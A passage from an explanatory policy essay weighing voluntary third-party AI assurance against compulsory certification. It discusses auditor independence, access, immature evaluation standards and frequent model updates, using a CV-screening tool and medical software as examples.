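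The audit wouldn't replace the company's duties in Paris, but work done for one could help with the other. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) says independent assessments often start from self-assessments, partly because the company has access to the relevant material. An auditor given the company's technical file could spend less time collecting information and more time checking it for mistakes.

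### What both kinds get wrong

The best evidence that it matters who pays the assessor comes from outside AI. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

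Two American proposals would bring part of this arrangement to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for a pooled fund, because many evaluators are small and can easily come to depend on one AI company. The EU has taken a partial step by having the Commission assign notified bodies to some systems.

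AI companies can influence evaluators through more than money. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask AI companies not to own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. They also ask evaluators to refuse any reward that depends on their findings and to keep full control of what they write.

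Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's longer independence standard has large gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. He also points out that an evaluator who hopes to be invited to the next evaluation has a reason to be lenient with the company in this one. California's AB 1405 addresses some of the employment problems, but a ban on job-hunting during an audit can't stop an auditor from wanting repeat business, and notified bodies want it too.

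Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies test one another's models, according to Rubio-Licht. A rival would have little reason to be lenient, but it would have reason to exaggerate faults and learn as much as possible about the model. The competing hospitals in the plan for assurance laboratories would have similar incentives.

Both kinds of assessor have trouble getting access, although notified bodies have legal rights to it and assurance firms have to negotiate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access". Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access does not by itself make the results useful. An auditor with every line of the CV tool's code would still need information about suitable applicants to judge the tool's quality. Raji and Buolamwini needed no inside access, because anyone could send photographs to the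 services they tested. Outsiders can't easily do this with a hiring tool that only employers can use.

The standards are also immature. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cites extensive guidance, including Partnership on AI's work on the assurance ecosystem, but says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more pessimistic about assessing the risk of losing control of advanced AI. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and that companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could verify. She would like companies to publish more of their evidence first. Her argument is much weaker for a scan reader or a CV tool, because people already know how to count missed cancers and rejected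 applicants.

Products also change more often than most schemes check them. If the CV company updates its model every month, a yearly audit examines one version in twelve. A four-year certificate would apply to 48 versions, unless the provider reported a change that might affect compliance. The CV company would decide for itself whether a change to its tool was substantial enough to need a new assessment, and would also carry out that assessment.

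### Voluntary, compulsory or both

The case for voluntary assurance is strongest where nobody yet knows what the criteria should be. An assessor can try a new test without waiting for a standards committee and look at whatever worries a particular customer. Voluntary checks also avoid what CDT calls "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). These are rules that protect large companies because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

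The best objection to voluntary assurance is that the companies most in need of a check are the least likely to buy one. A careless vendor saves the cost of an audit and of fixing the problems it would find, so it may be able to charge less than a careful one. Customers could correct this by insisting on evidence, but the job applicants and patients who suffer most of the harm aren't the customers.

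Compulsory certification also covers careless vendors, and it gives someone the power to refuse certification. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around algorithmic auditing. They recommended that the law require independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, and perhaps accreditation for auditors. New York's law requires independent audits and some publication of the findings, and California will register auditors, but neither state has set a standard that a hiring tool must meet.

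The main risk of a compulsory scheme is that it can require the wrong check and still reassure people. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) cites a New York law whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The PIP implants were certified throughout the fraud. Compulsory schemes can also neglect ordinary products. Broadband Breakfast reports CDT's concern that industry proposals in the US mostly deal with catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Those proposals would not help, for example, an applicant over 50 whom a CV tool rejected.

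These problems are a stronger argument for improving compulsory checks than for using voluntary ones. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable. Results depended on details such as who chooses the auditor and what happens after the audit. Legislators can change both, whereas a voluntary auditor can only ask the client to change them.

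Some people want to combine assurance and certification. The European technology think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit independent assessors of general-purpose models. It also wants the AI Office and member states to support a market for these assessors with grants and competitions. A similar arrangement for medical software would keep the certificate as a minimum and pay for local tests at hospitals that can't afford them. For hiring tools, the EU could keep internal control but require an accredited outsider to check the results. That check would cost less than full certification and would probably have exposed the age gap.

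Using both means that vendors pay twice, but a more serious problem is that each assessor may rely on the other. The notified body may accept a modest study because it expects hospitals to test the product locally, and the hospitals may then skip those tests because the product has a certificate. Bogen calls for a clear division of responsibilities. If every certificate listed the questions that the notified body had left to the customer, the hospital in Munich would at least know which tests it still had to do.
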